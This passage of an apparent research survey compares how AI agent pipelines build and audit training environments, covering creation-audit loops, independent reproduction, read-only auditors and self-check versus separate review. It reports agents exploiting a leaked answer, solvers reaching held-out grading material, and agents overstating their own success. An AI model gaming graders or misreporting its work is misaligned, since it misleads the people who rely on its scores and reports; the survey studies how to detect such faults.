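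The search works best for published data, such as the measured size of the planet WASP-12b, which it can find in astronomical papers. It cannot check invented records, such as those in a task for Aerobridge, a program for managing drone flights. The solver must add up one operator's flight time in October 2023. The expected answer is 135 minutes, from one flight of 45 minutes and one of 90, and both flights come from the task's own setup data. The answer can match the database exactly and still rest on a misreading of the instruction, because the same model wrote both. Aggarwal and colleagues don't say whether the task is repaired when a value is contradicted, or whether the value is only removed from the scoring model's information.

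### Tasks added after the audit

The collection contains far more tasks than Gym-Anything describes auditing. An agent tried about five seed tasks per application in the running software, which comes to at most about 1,000 of the 12,103 tasks, or 8%. The cheaper model wrote the rest from these examples.

In the start-state test, 88.9% of tasks passed with seeds and 55.2% passed without, so the failure rate was about four times as high without seeds. For this test, Aggarwal and colleagues report neither the number of tasks nor any human check of the model's verdicts.

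A closer look at three of the applications suggests why. Without seeds, the setup scripts often just started the program and opened a web address. With seeds, the scripts were 50 to 164 lines long and did substantial work, such as downloading images from the Hubble telescope's archives or filling several database tables. Tasks written from seeds were also longer, typically 50 to 80 steps compared with 30 to 50. They needed more setup and still failed less often, so the gain is unlikely to come from simpler tasks.

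This is good evidence for giving a model working examples before it writes tasks. Neither group of tasks was audited, so the comparison can't show whether auditing helps.

The start-state filter that followed is much narrower than an audit. It would probably have caught none of the faults that the table lists for the five audited environments. Odoo's script opened the right screen, Wireshark started with the right file, and SeisComP worked. In PEBL and Graphite, the fault was in the instruction, and the start state could still match it. The filter also doesn't test difficulty. One sample task, for the image editor GIMP, requires only applying an image filter that makes a picture look blocky.

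At least one task with a leaked answer got into the collection. A later PEBL task asks the solver to fit models to participants' data and to exclude a fake participant, a bot, "using data-driven criteria". The instruction includes the bot's identifier, PRL-999. One agent excluded PRL-999 by name in its code, without computing anything to identify it, and still scored 90 out of 100 on the task checklist. A separate check for shortcuts flagged the attempt. Aggarwal and colleagues do not say which stage produced this task or whether an auditor ever read it. The leak resembles the "19" in Wireshark, but it was found only through a solver's attempt.

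The rule about real data also loosened after the audit stage. When describing the benefits of seeds, Aggarwal and colleagues praise some scripts for generating synthetic telescope images with physically plausible noise. The audit checklist calls for data that is not synthetically generated, so these images would not meet it. They may be adequate for astronomy practice, and knowing the amount of noise makes the correct answer easier to calculate. Still, the checklist is not a reliable description of every task in the collection.

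### Feasible tasks and completed tasks

The audit checklist required evidence that a task was feasible, but not that anyone had completed it. Some creation agents provided evidence of completion anyway. For example, the Odoo folder includes one image of a finished lead worth $45,000 and another of a sale marked as won.

A correct start state is weak evidence that a task with many steps can be completed, because the obstacle may come later. In PEBL, for example, the experiment can open normally even though its instruction gives the wrong keys. A task can also start on the right screen but fail later because the export function crashes or the solver lacks permission to save a file. The technical checks test some of these operations, but only one at a time.

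Later attempts by other agents give some idea of how many tasks have a known solution. To collect training examples, Aggarwal and colleagues had the model Kimi-K 2.5 try each of about 10,000 training tasks up to four times. It produced roughly 2,000 successful attempts, so it succeeded on at most about a fifth of the tasks. On CUA-World-Long, the best model passed 55 of the 200 tasks (27.5%), even with a limit of 2,000 steps and no cost cap. For the remaining tasks, the failed attempts alone don't show whether a task is hard or impossible, or whether the scoring model judged the attempts wrongly.

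An analysis of 2,981 attempts by Gemini 3 Flash offers a further hint. On average, 23% of the steps in failed attempts involved what Aggarwal and colleagues call access blockers, such as failed logins and unresponsive services, compared with 4% in successful attempts. These figures don't measure how many environments were broken, because a solver can cause a failed login by mistyping a password. But a faulty setup script can also make a service unreachable, and the analysis does not separate the two causes.

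### Defects remaining after acceptance

Gym-Anything doesn't report how many defects remained in accepted environments, how many environments failed their first audit, or how many findings the creation agents repaired. Its published examples, comparisons and lists together name 13 of the 200 applications in connection with an audit finding.

People looked at all 200 tasks in CUA-World-Long, which is part of the collection, and an agent reworked those that were not set up correctly or did not meet the quality guidelines. Gym-Anything does not give the number of reworked tasks, which would show how many faults had survived the agents' own testing of these tasks.

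The nearest available figure for what the audits missed comes from a comparison on ten applications. An auditor from a different model found an average of 2.1 more issues per environment than a same-model auditor, most of them of low or moderate severity. The figure measures what one audit missed relative to the other, before any further repairs, and doesn't count any faults that both missed.

Users of the tool that Gym-Anything released could count some of the remaining faults by checking whether the last repairs resolved the problems still flagged in the final audit reports. Finding the faults that no auditor flagged would require taking a random sample of accepted environments, solving their tasks from start to finish, and running the graders on both right and wrong answers.

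## RSI-Forge: acceptance by independent reproduction

Gym-Anything's auditors could pass an environment in which nobody had completed a task. *RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline from the data company Scale AI that requires a successful attempt at the task before accepting an environment. The pipeline turns published research papers into environments. One agent builds the task, a second reviews it, and a third has to implement the published method from scratch and beat a simple starting solution. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an agent improves its own capabilities and uses the gains to guide further changes. The project built 210 environments in 18 fields, including robotics, chemistry and quantitative finance.

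### What the environments contain

Each environment poses a problem with one number to improve, such as the error of a weather estimate or the distance a walking robot can cover. The solver receives a working program, called the starting solution, and modifies or replaces it within a compute budget. It can test its changes on a development set any number of times. The grader then runs the final program on a held-out test set. The two sets must differ in some documented condition, such as the simulation settings, so a random split of the same cases does not qualify.

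Wang and colleagues screened 10,800 recent papers and found 2,117 eligible. The criteria included a measured baseline, a method that fits the compute budget and a metric that a deterministic script can calculate. Scoring by script removes much of the judgement that made Gym-Anything's desktop tasks hard to grade, though the script can still measure the wrong thing.

### The three roles

| Agent | Job | Works from | Withheld |
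|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Writes the instructions, starting solution, data code and grader | The paper | Nothing |
| Reviewer | Checks that the instructions are clear and the grader measures the stated objective | The instructions, the implementation and the results of automated checks | The author's context |
| Reproducer | Implements the paper's method and submits it as a solver would | The paper, the instructions, the development data and the grader that solvers can use | The author's implementation, the construction history, the test data and the target score |

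The author is the creation agent in this loop and the reviewer is the audit agent. Gym-Anything has no counterpart to the reproducer.

The author also implements the paper's method for preliminary checks. If the reproducer could read that code, it could copy the implementation, including any misreading of the paper, and its success would show little more than that the code can be run again.

Automated checks first test whether the components run, whether the grader executes a solver's submitted code, and whether score differences exceed the variation between repeated evaluations. The reviewer then examines the environment. If it approves, the reproducer writes its version of the method, with the same submission interface and compute budget as a solver, and the grader scores it on the test set. The reviewer reads the reproduction report, and a final end-to-end test confirms that the environment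 can start, accept a submission and grade it.

Acceptance requires the reviewer's approval and successful checks at every stage. The author gets at most three repair attempts per stage, and the pipeline rejects an environment that still fails. This is an effective gate in Jarmak's sense, unlike the audit in the released Gym-Anything tool, but Wang and colleagues don't say whether a late repair sends the environment back through the earlier stages. A fifth of the accepted environments needed a repair during end-to-end testing, after the reproducer had finished. If such a repair changed the grader, the reproduced score might come from an earlier version.

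In the main run, all three agents were separate sessions of Claude Opus 5. Wang and colleagues caution that separate contexts do not establish that the agents' errors are independent.

### A worked example

In one environment, the solver estimates the state of a weather simulation from a small set of alternative forecasts (an ensemble) and noisy observations of half the state's components. The starting solution combines the forecasts and observations using a basic version of the ensemble Kalman method, a standard technique. The solver can test changes on 160 development cases, and the grader uses 324 cases from different simulation conditions. The score is the mean error, so lower is better.

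The starting solution had an error of 1.786 on the test set, and the reproducer's version of the paper's method had 1.390. The author had set a target of 1.156. To compare environments with different units, RSI-Forge converts a raw score v into

b(v) = (v − w) / (u − w),

where w is the score of the starting solution and u is the target. The starting solution therefore gets 0 and the target gets 1. For the reproduced method,

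b(1.390) = (1.390 − 1.786) / (1.156 − 1.786) = (−0.396) / (−0.630) ≈ 0.629.

The reproduction cut the error by 22% and covered about 63% of the distance to the target. The 63% figure depends heavily on two reference points the author measured, the starting solution's error and the target. If the target were 1.000, the figure would be about 50%. If the target stayed the same but the starting solution were weaker, with an error of 2.500, it would be about 83%. The target may be unreachable, because it can come from a theoretical bound or from a solution that uses information the solver lacks.

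The acceptance rule only requires comparing 1.390 with 1.786. The target affects acceptance only if the reproduced score comes too close to it, in which case the author has to revise the target or the task conditions.

### Why a reproduction is stronger evidence

The score of 1.390 required an agent that had never seen the author's solution to understand the instructions, write a valid program and stay within the budget. The grader then had to run that program on cases the agent had not seen. The score also shows that the starting solution can be improved and that the grader rewards at least one better method. A screenshot of the weather program would show only that it had started. The creation agent also has less control over the score than over a Gym-Anything evidence folder, where it chose what to record.

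A measured score is also more reliable than an agent's report of success. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce one chosen result from each of 100 machine learning papers. The agents claimed success in 128 runs, but a separate model that traced the reported numbers back to logs and outputs confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 overreported its successes, claiming 43 when the auditor confirmed 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, claiming 19 when the auditor confirmed 27.

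Computer scientists draw a similar distinction when checking published results. The reviewing guidelines of FSE, a software engineering conference, define one badge for results that another team obtained partly with the original authors' artifacts and another for results obtained without them. An older version of *Artifact Review and Badging*, a policy of the computing society ACM, called repetition with the authors' artifacts "a weak form of reproducibility". RSI-Forge's reproducer falls between the two because it writes its own implementation but relies on the author's instructions, development data and grader. It therefore cannot measure the result independently.

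### What a reproduction leaves unproved

The reproducer only has to beat the starting solution, so an incomplete or mistaken version of the method can pass if that solution is weak enough. The reproducer does not have to match the paper's result, and often could not, because the author has shrunk the problem to fit the compute budget.

RECLAIM suggests that such versions are common. Thirty-three of its papers had no released code, so the agents had to write the method from the paper, as RSI-Forge's reproducer does. The best agent matched the chosen result for 15% of these papers. Across all 400 runs, the agents' most common procedural mistake was writing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers (63 cases). Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so these rates do not carry over to Claude Opus 5. Their standard was also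 stricter than beating a starting solution.

Solver results from RSI-Forge are consistent with this concern but don't confirm it. Wang and colleagues had four models attempt 120 of the environments in three successive sessions each. In 68 environments, at least one model beat the reproduced method. The median normalised score of the reproduction was 0.46 in those 68 and 0.76 in the other 52. Poor reproductions would produce this pattern, but so would published methods that are easy to improve on. In either case, beating one agent's version of the method on a reduced problem is a much smaller achievement than improving on the paper.

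A faulty grader can also go undetected during reproduction. If it measures the wrong quantity for both the starting solution and the reproduction, the reproduction can still score higher. The reviewer, which is another run of the model that wrote the grader, is responsible for catching this.

A sound environment may also be rejected if the reproducer fails because it is a weak programmer in that field or because the paper omits a detail. Wang and colleagues do not release the reasons for rejection, so outsiders cannot count such cases.

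*Scientist World* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) instead compares the reproduced scores with the results reported in the original paper. Its pipeline turned 1,000 papers into environments with no human review, and it reports that 99% of the reproduced scores were within a small margin of the published ones. This figure is hard to interpret because the pipeline also lets agents scale experiments down and requires only that the result point in the same direction as the paper's. The comparison could still catch a reproduction that beats a weak baseline but falls far short of the published method.

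In other respects, RSI-Forge's design tests less. The agents take turns in one shared workspace, so later reproducers inherit earlier reproducers' code. Reproduction also happens before another agent writes the task, so it cannot show whether a newcomer could understand the instructions. A verifier that took no part in construction audits the finished environment, and the pipeline rotates between model families to reduce shared blind spots. RSI-Forge could add a comparison with the paper wherever the reduced task still allows one, without giving the reproducer access to the author's code.

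### Rejections, repairs and cost

Wang and colleagues began 213 construction attempts with Claude Opus 5 and stopped once they had 180 accepted environments.

| Stage | Attempts that passed | Attempts that did not | Accepted environments repaired at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 199 | 14 | 53% |
| Build | 198 | 1 | 45% |
| Independent reproduction | 189 | 9 | 21% |
| End-to-end testing | 180 | 9 | 20% |

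About 85% of the attempts ended in acceptance. This rate is not an estimate of how many of the 2,117 eligible papers would work, because most of them never entered construction. These counts exclude another 30 environments, built with GPT-5.6-sol instead of Claude Opus 5, which bring the total to 210.

Of the accepted environments, 79% had failed at least one check and needed a revision. The reproduction stage stopped fewer attempts than the design stage, but the reviewer had already approved these environments twice. Of the 198 environments that reached reproduction, nine did not pass and about 38 were eventually accepted after a repair at that stage, together almost a quarter. Some of these failures may have been the reproducer's fault, but there were enough to suggest that reading files and running scripted checks had missed real problems. Wang and colleagues did not run the pipeline without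 the reproducer or the reviewer, so the contribution of each role remains unknown.

Construction used a median of 170 million tokens per accepted environment. Of the input tokens, 99.6% were cache reads, meaning text that the model had already processed and could reuse, so the cost is lower than the total suggests. The author used a median of 82% of the tokens, the reviewer 14% and the reproducer 3%, so reproduction added little to the total.

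### Defects in the checks themselves

To find out what went wrong during construction, Wang and colleagues had a model label the passages in the records where the author was making repairs. The four most common defects were:

- checks unable to detect the intended failure (66% of repair passages)
- incorrect or incomplete instructions (63%)
- checks that inspected a different copy of the code (54%)
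- score gains without the intended work (37%)

The percentages are shares of passages, so an environment with many repairs is counted many times. They add up to 220%, which means a typical passage involved more than one defect.

Wang and colleagues give only short labels for these categories, but the earlier expenses task can illustrate them. Suppose a script is meant to confirm that the grader rejects a wrong total. It submits a workbook with no Summary sheet, and the grader rejects it because the sheet is missing. The script reports success, but it cannot detect the fault it was written to catch, which is that the grader would accept any number in cell B2. In another version, the script submits a proper workbook with a wrong total but tests the grader in the author's working folder, while the environment runs an older copy stored elsewhere. The logged result is accurate for the copy tested,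 but that is not the copy the environment uses.

Both faults limit what an auditor can learn from a log. A check that passes whatever the code does cannot show that the author's claims are wrong. An auditor that reads only the line "wrong total rejected" cannot tell that the check always passes. To find out, it would have to read the script, or break the grader on purpose and see whether the check fails.

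A successful reproduction would not reliably expose either fault, because the reproducer submits honest work. For example, a grader that accepts anything in B2 also accepts the correct total. RSI-Forge's requirement for a higher score gives some protection, since a grader that gave every program the same score would fail it. However, a grader that rewards a shortcut as well as good work could still pass.

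### Ratings from experts and agent judges

Wang and colleagues asked people with doctorates in the relevant fields to rate 90 of the accepted environments, with one expert rating each environment. Three agent judges, based on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, rated the same environments. Both groups scored each environment on nine qualities from 1 to 5. The table gives the overall means and the scores for seven of the nine qualities.

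| Quality | Experts | Agent judges |
|---|---|---|
| One idea does not exhaust the task | 3.09 | 3.98 |
| Faithfulness to the paper | 3.72 | 4.22 |
| Resistance to shortcuts | 4.09 | 4.67 |
| Meaningful difference between development and test sets | 4.33 | 4.67 |
| Validity of the metric | 4.40 | 4.49 |
| Ability to tell better solutions from worse ones | 4.74 | 4.65 |
| Room above the starting solution | 4.81 | 4.89 |
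| Mean of all nine | 4.24 | 4.54 |

The two groups nearly agreed on the room for improvement over the starting solution, which the pipeline tests directly through the reproduction. They differed most on whether a single idea could exhaust a task. The acceptance rule does not test this, so a task can pass even if one quick change captures most of the available gain. An expert gave one environment the lowest rating because a search method supplied with the task covered about 69% of the range between the starting solution and the target in roughly five minutes of processor time.

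Part of this disagreement may come from unequal information. The experts could see summaries of solvers' scores over successive sessions, but the agent judges could not. The expert in the search-method case also cited solvers that had reached the target in their first session. Such results would matter most for judging the quality with the widest gap, so the difference of 0.89 is not a reliable measure of how much better the experts judged.

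The ratings also depended on the choice of judges. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the highest mean rating on every quality. Excluding it lowers the agents' overall mean from 4.54 to 4.39 and halves the gap with the experts, though the gaps on exhaustion and shortcuts remain the largest.

Disagreements about faithfulness often concerned what the author had removed to save compute. One task came from a paper on recognising what people see or hear from recordings of their brain activity. The author replaced the real recordings with small synthetic arrays and the paper's neural network with a linear model. The expert rated its faithfulness 2, while the agent judges averaged 4.5. A solver could do well on this task without facing the difficulties of real brain data.

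Only one expert rated each environment, so the ratings don't measure how often two experts would disagree. They also don't measure the share of accepted environments with a serious defect. That would take a different kind of study, such as a blinded human audit.

### Grading materials within the solver's reach

To keep test data away from solvers, the RSI-Forge grader loads it into memory and deletes the copy on disk before running a submitted program. Some accepted environments still left other grading materials accessible.

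Wang and colleagues had a model label the transcripts to measure how often solvers used this access. Four solver models each ran a series of three sessions in each of 120 environments. In 22 of the 480 series (4.6%), the transcript recorded access to held-out material or to another run's graded record. No human checked the labels, and the method would miss access that left no trace in the transcript. The figure also counts only access that solvers used, so more environments may have allowed it.

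Leaving out the 22 series changes no model's median score by more than 0.006 and doesn't change the ranking. In four of the 68 environments where a model beat the reproduced method, at least one winning session had such a flag. The comparison between models therefore seems reliable. But a median hardly moves when a few scores are inflated, so it would be a poor measure of how such attempts affect training.

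The end-to-end test confirmed that each environment could start, accept a submission and grade it, but not that the solver had no access to the grading materials. The reproducer was also unlikely to discover such access, because its job was to implement a known method. A more direct test would give an agent the solver's access and instruct it to raise the score by any means. Careful reading can also reveal flaws. One expert noticed that an environment supplied parameters and definitions of the hidden test families, so a program could branch on those definitions instead of estimating the quantity the task asked for. Wang and colleagues accept that this was a defect.

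They make the collection available only on request, because anyone with the test data and grading key could score well without solving the tasks.

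## Auditors that inspect the running system themselves

The evidence folders in Gym-Anything hold records that the audited agent collects and hands over (supplied evidence). These records can be mislabelled, as two of Odoo's screenshots were, or leave out the screen that shows an error.

A correct record can also go out of date. Suppose the creation agent in the expenses task takes a screenshot of the open workbook, then edits the setup script in a way that stops it from copying expenses.xlsx into place. The screenshot is genuine, but the next agent to start the task will find no file.

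An auditor that starts the task itself would notice the missing file. Because it gathers its own evidence, it decides where to look and sees the system's current state. Two systems from August and September 2026 use such auditors. These auditors examine finished work, whereas RSI-Forge's reproducer had to redo the task.

### LongHorizon-Harness

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba for long computer tasks, such as repairing a spreadsheet and documenting the repair. A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and controls when it runs. As in a creation-audit loop, one agent changes files and programs and another judges the result, though this system doesn't build training environments.

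The work proceeds in rounds:

1. A manager writes a subtask with a goal, acceptance criteria and limits on what may change. It has no access to the computer.
2. An executor carries out the subtask in a fresh context and writes a short report.
3. An auditor, also in a fresh context, inspects the computer and reports what it found.
4. The manager updates its record of requirements, files and facts, then chooses the next subtask or stops.

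The auditor receives the executor's report but not the log of its actions or its reasoning. It may use the report to locate a file, but it must base its verdict on what it observes. It looks at the screen for desktop work and inspects files, logs and running processes for command-line work. It can scroll or change the view but cannot edit files or do anything else that alters the result. The harness monitors the relevant files during the audit, and if the auditor changes one, its report can no longer be used to mark a requirement as complete.

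Each audit report rates the subtask as complete, incomplete or blocked, and separately rates integrity, such as whether a file has a valid origin. It also lists the facts the auditor verified, with evidence, and the remaining gaps. The manager may mark a requirement as complete only if clean audit evidence supports it, so an executor's claim to have finished is not enough.

In a task with Airflow, a program that schedules data jobs, the folder held a screenshot of one view mislabeled as another. The auditor rejected it, and the manager assigned a new subtask to capture the right view. An auditor that only reads a folder can also catch this kind of fault, as the Odoo auditor did in a similar case.

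In a second case, the task was to apply the correct heading styles in a document. A heading can look large and bold on screen while having the wrong style, so the auditor read the document's underlying XML and confirmed the style of all 15 headings.

The task required the agent to apply the styles through the word processor, and a run without the harness scored zero because the agent had edited the XML directly. If both methods produce the same styles, an auditor that checks only the styles in the final file cannot tell which method the agent used.

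### Benchmark results

The main experiments used the model Qwen 3.7-Plus in all three roles, and a smaller one used Claude Opus 4.7.

| Benchmark | Model | Baseline | With the harness | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, 114 desktop and command-line tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
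| OSWorld 2.0, 108 desktop tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many output tokens |
| OSWorld 2.0, subset of 34 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% | Not reported |

On WeaveBench, passes rose from 59 to 92. Both runs used the same model and the same coding tool, Claude Code, so the harness is a plausible cause. But besides adding an auditor, the harness divides the task, gives each subtask a fresh context and allows up to 25 rounds. Ma and colleagues report no version with only the auditor removed, so the auditor's share of the gain is unknown. A suitable test would let the manager rely on the executor's report while holding the number of rounds and tokens constant.

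The OSWorld comparison is weaker because the baseline agent used only the mouse and keyboard, while the harness could also run commands. In the Claude Opus 4.7 subset, the harness completed 12 tasks and the baseline completed seven. The harness did not complete three of the seven tasks the baseline completed, and it scored zero on two of those three. Each system has only one score per task, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

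The Terminal-Bench results suggest that inspection helps in system administration, where an auditor can check directly whether a program is installed or a service is running. Successes rose from 16 to 24 out of 27 runs in system administration, but fell from 19 to 16 out of 24 in data science and from 11 to 9 out of 12 in mathematics. These samples are small, but Ma and colleagues expect trouble in some such tasks because the correct answer may depend on a hidden threshold or scoring convention that can't be found by inspecting the computer. If the manager misreads the task, its acceptance criteria will be wrong too, and the result can be what Ma and colleagues call "a confidently verified wrong answer". The auditor also sees the original task, so it has a chance to object unless it misreads the task in the same way.

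### An auditor that builds and runs the program

In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 rebuild ten Linux command-line programs from their manuals. The programs ranged from cat, which prints files, to make, which builds software according to a list of rules. The agents could not read or run the installed originals. Because the researchers could, and because they also tested the finished programs in ways the auditors had not, the study shows what the audits missed more clearly than Gym-Anything's published cases do.

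One agent first turned the manual into a feature checklist and a test oracle, which in this study was a suite of test cases. Others designed the program and wrote the code. The auditor then started in a clean context, read the source code, built the program and ran it on selected inputs. It compared the program with the manual, the checklist, the tests and the design, and gave one of three verdicts:

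- Accept, if it found no missing feature and no departure from the manual.
- Kick back, which returned the program to the coding agent with a list of faults.
- Escalate, which asked a person to settle an ambiguity in the manual.

A program counted as complete only if the first auditor accepted it and it passed the full test suite. A second auditor then looked for security faults, using tools that detect memory errors while a program runs. After every security repair, the program went back through the first audit. The default loop in Gym-Anything does not repeat the audit after its last repairs.

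Shafique and colleagues report that small programs generally needed only a few rounds, while make needed more than 20, plus 14 rounds of security audits. They don't give the total number of audits that sent work back. In grep, which searches text, an auditor found a missing option that four earlier audits and two test suites had missed. In less, which displays text a page at a time, the security auditor's tools reported more than 200 uses of uninitialised memory. One round of repairs fixed a resource leak in that program, but the next audit found three more instances, and a later audit found the last one.

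Some findings were false. One auditor claimed that grep should reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines, although the manual defines a negative value as "unlimited". The coding agent made the change, which broke a correct feature. The next auditor caught the error because it reread the manual instead of trusting the earlier report, and it had the change reversed.

### Faults that remained after the audits

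The program `less` accepted eleven options and stored their values but never used them. Four audits failed to detect this, as did a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some of the agent-written tests checked only that the program accepted an option, so they could pass even if the option had no effect.

The failure of make was more serious. It passed all the agents' own tests and more than 20 audits, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, including the database PostgreSQL. The missing features took about another week to implement and debug. The auditors could have run a large build themselves, but their instructions directed them to the manual, the checklist and the tests, so gathering their own evidence did not reveal the problem.

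As a final test, Shafique and colleagues used fuzzing, which feeds a program many random or mutated inputs and records crashes and hangs. They had barred the security auditor from fuzzing to keep the test independent. The test revealed 24 distinct failures, 19 in the human-written programs and five in the agents' versions. Three of the five came from libraries that the human-written versions also used. The other two were extremely slow calculations. In one, ptx, which builds an index of words, took more than ten minutes on a 2.6 MB file without line breaks.

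This is a good result for the agents' programs, but fuzzing cannot detect an option that does nothing. A missing feature can even improve the score. One input crashed the original dash shell, while the agents' version rejected the input as a syntax error because it did not support one of the constructs used.

### Records that the agent does not write

Inspecting a finished system may not reveal how an agent produced it, as the heading task showed. HarnessAudit, a framework by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), records the process through channels outside the agents' control. The surrounding software logs every tool call and every message between agents in an append-only file, and it saves the state of the environment before and after the run. The audit rules stay hidden until the run ends. HarnessAudit uses these records to check whether agents exceed their permissions, but the principle would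 also suit environment audits. Gym-Anything's library, for instance, could take a screenshot whenever a task starts and store it where the creation agent cannot write.

### Costs and limits

Inspection uses a substantial share of the tokens. The auditor in LongHorizon-Harness used 19% of the tokens on WeaveBench, 25% of the output tokens on OSWorld and 38% of the tokens on Terminal-Bench. The manager never used more than about 8%. The experiments limited each audit to five minutes. The documentation for the released tool, also titled *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), gives a default limit of ten minutes, which users can change. A large application may need much of that time to start.

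Auditors that operate the software can find more faults, but they take longer. In an engineering post, Anthropic describes an evaluator that clicks through a web application as a user would. When testing a music program, the evaluator reported that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound, which a screenshot would not show. The whole run, including planning and building, took about four hours and cost about $124. In earlier tests, the evaluator had missed bugs in deeply nested features. Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only for tasks the current model can't do reliably alone. This is one engineer's judgement from a few builds, without measured error rates.

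A read-only auditor could not safely press that button if doing so saved a new recording. In the expenses task, it could not type a wrong total into B2 to test the grader. The restriction exists because an auditor that starts a missing database service, for example, could make a broken environment look sound. Giving the auditor a disposable copy would let it save, delete and break things without affecting the original. The copy would have to match the version that other agents will use, a condition the checks in RSI-Forge did not always meet.

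A running system can itself be evidence supplied by the creation agent if the auditor inspects it in the state that agent left it. For example, the creation agent might load the expense claims by hand while testing and leave the program open. An auditor that looks at the screen will see the claims, even though the setup script never loads them. To avoid this, the auditor has to reset the environment and run the scripts from the beginning. The auditor in Shafique and colleagues' study did something similar when it built each program from source.

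Some faults appear only on certain inputs. If a fault affects 1% of possible inputs and an auditor tries 50 at random, the chance that it sees the fault at least once is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

It would need about 300 inputs to raise the chance to 95%. An auditor that reads the code can do better by choosing inputs that reach suspicious parts of it. In dash, the security auditors suspected that a syntax error could leave old data behind, so they constructed inputs containing a null byte and reproduced an endless loop. This method works less well for a feature the creation agent never wrote, because there is no faulty code to lead the auditor to it. The auditor then depends on a checklist that names the feature or on a realistic job that needs it.

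## Self-checking compared with separate review in 17 designs

None of the systems described so far comes with a controlled comparison between an agent that checks its own work and a separate auditor. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides one for coding tasks, covering 17 ways of adding checks to an agent. In 13, the agent checks its own work, and in the other four a separate auditor checks it. The agents wrote and repaired programs instead of building environments, but the choice of who checks the work is the same.

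Zhang and colleagues tested seven coding models, including Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.7-Code, on about 30 tasks of mixed difficulty chosen from each of two benchmarks. The benchmarks were Terminal-Bench 2.1, which contains command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, where models fix reported problems in existing software projects. Each model tried each task three times under each design, and the benchmarks' own tests scored the results. Without added checks, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks.

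### Four places to add a check

The designs fall into four layers, according to when the check happens:

- **Initial instructions** (two designs) tell the agent at the start to run what it builds, read the output and fix any defects.
- **Reminders** (three designs) repeat this advice during the work, either every few turns or after each edit, up to four times.
- **Completion gates** (eight designs) reopen the work once, usually when the agent tries to stop. Some ask it to reread its changes or run the result. Others only tell it that the task is not complete.
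- **Independent review** (four designs) hands the work to a separate model in a fresh context, which runs its own checks and returns its findings.

The agents could have checked their work much more often. In Terminal-Bench runs without added checks, they ran a recognisable check between one edit and the next only 6% to 14% of the time, depending on the model.

A completion gate in this sense is weaker than an acceptance gate, because after one rejection message the harness accepts whatever the agent delivers next. The agent also receives a false message that an automated verification has found the task incomplete. No verification has taken place, and correct work gets the same message as faulty work. Like the re-prompt in Gym-Anything, the message contains no information about what is wrong.

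The separate auditor, which the paper calls a critic, receives the task and the agent's changes and can run commands in the same workspace, but it may not alter the work. It lists the task's requirements, weights them by importance and tests each one by running the program. It is instructed to calculate expected answers from the task description, not from the agent's code, and to count a requirement as met only if a test it ran shows it. If the critic objects, the agent receives the findings and revises. Here too, the final repairs are accepted without another review.

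### Gains and costs

The table gives the average change in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points, and the cost relative to a run without added checks. Review costs include the auditor and the revisions that follow.

| Layer | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| Reminders | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 |
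| Completion gates | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 for rejection |
| Independent review | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 |

The best self-check was a rejection message that could also arrive early, once the agent had used 80% of its time. It gained 6.0 and 6.2 points on the two benchmarks. This was about the same as the weakest review design on Terminal-Bench and better than three of the four review designs on SWE-bench. The accuracy advantage of separate review therefore comes mainly from Terminal-Bench.

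The difference in cost is clearer. After a rejection, the median run continued for 12 to 19 more steps, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 6 after a request to reread the changes. All of those steps use the expensive coding model. An auditor sends work back only when it objects, and this auditor, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus, costs between a quarter and a third as much per output token as GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro or Kimi-K2.7-Code. A more expensive auditor would narrow the difference in cost.

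Zhang and colleagues' recommendation against self-checking at completion seems too broad. An early request to run and recheck the work gained 4.8 and 4.1 points on the two benchmarks, at 1.13 and 1.20 times the baseline cost. The design in which the auditor saw the changes and followed up on the agent's claims gained only about one point more on each.

The study reports no confidence intervals for any of these averages. The smallest reported changes imply about 84 trials per model on Terminal-Bench, or roughly 580 across the seven models. If all trials were independent, the difference between two designs that each solve about 62% of tasks would have a standard error of

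√(2 × 0.62 × 0.38 / 580) ≈ 0.028,

and a 95% margin of about 5.6 points. The best review design beat the best gate by 3.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.4 on SWE-bench, so chance could account for either difference. For these particular tasks the margin is probably smaller, since a task that a model almost always solves or almost always fails adds little random variation. For a single model, the same calculation gives a margin of nearly 15 points.

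The choice of tasks may also have affected the gains. For SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the task set after seeing how the models did without added checks, partly to include tasks with room for improvement. Some of those tasks may have had low scores through bad luck. If the comparison reused the same baseline runs, later runs would tend to look better even if the added checks didn't help. The paper doesn't say whether they reran the baselines. Reusing them would raise the apparent gain of every design and leave the differences between designs mostly intact.

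### Differences between models

The averages hide large differences between models. The next table compares the best gate with the review design that had the highest average on SWE-bench. In that design, the auditor saw only the changes and worked from the task's requirements.

| Model | Gate, Terminal-Bench | Review, Terminal-Bench | Gate, SWE-bench | Review, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
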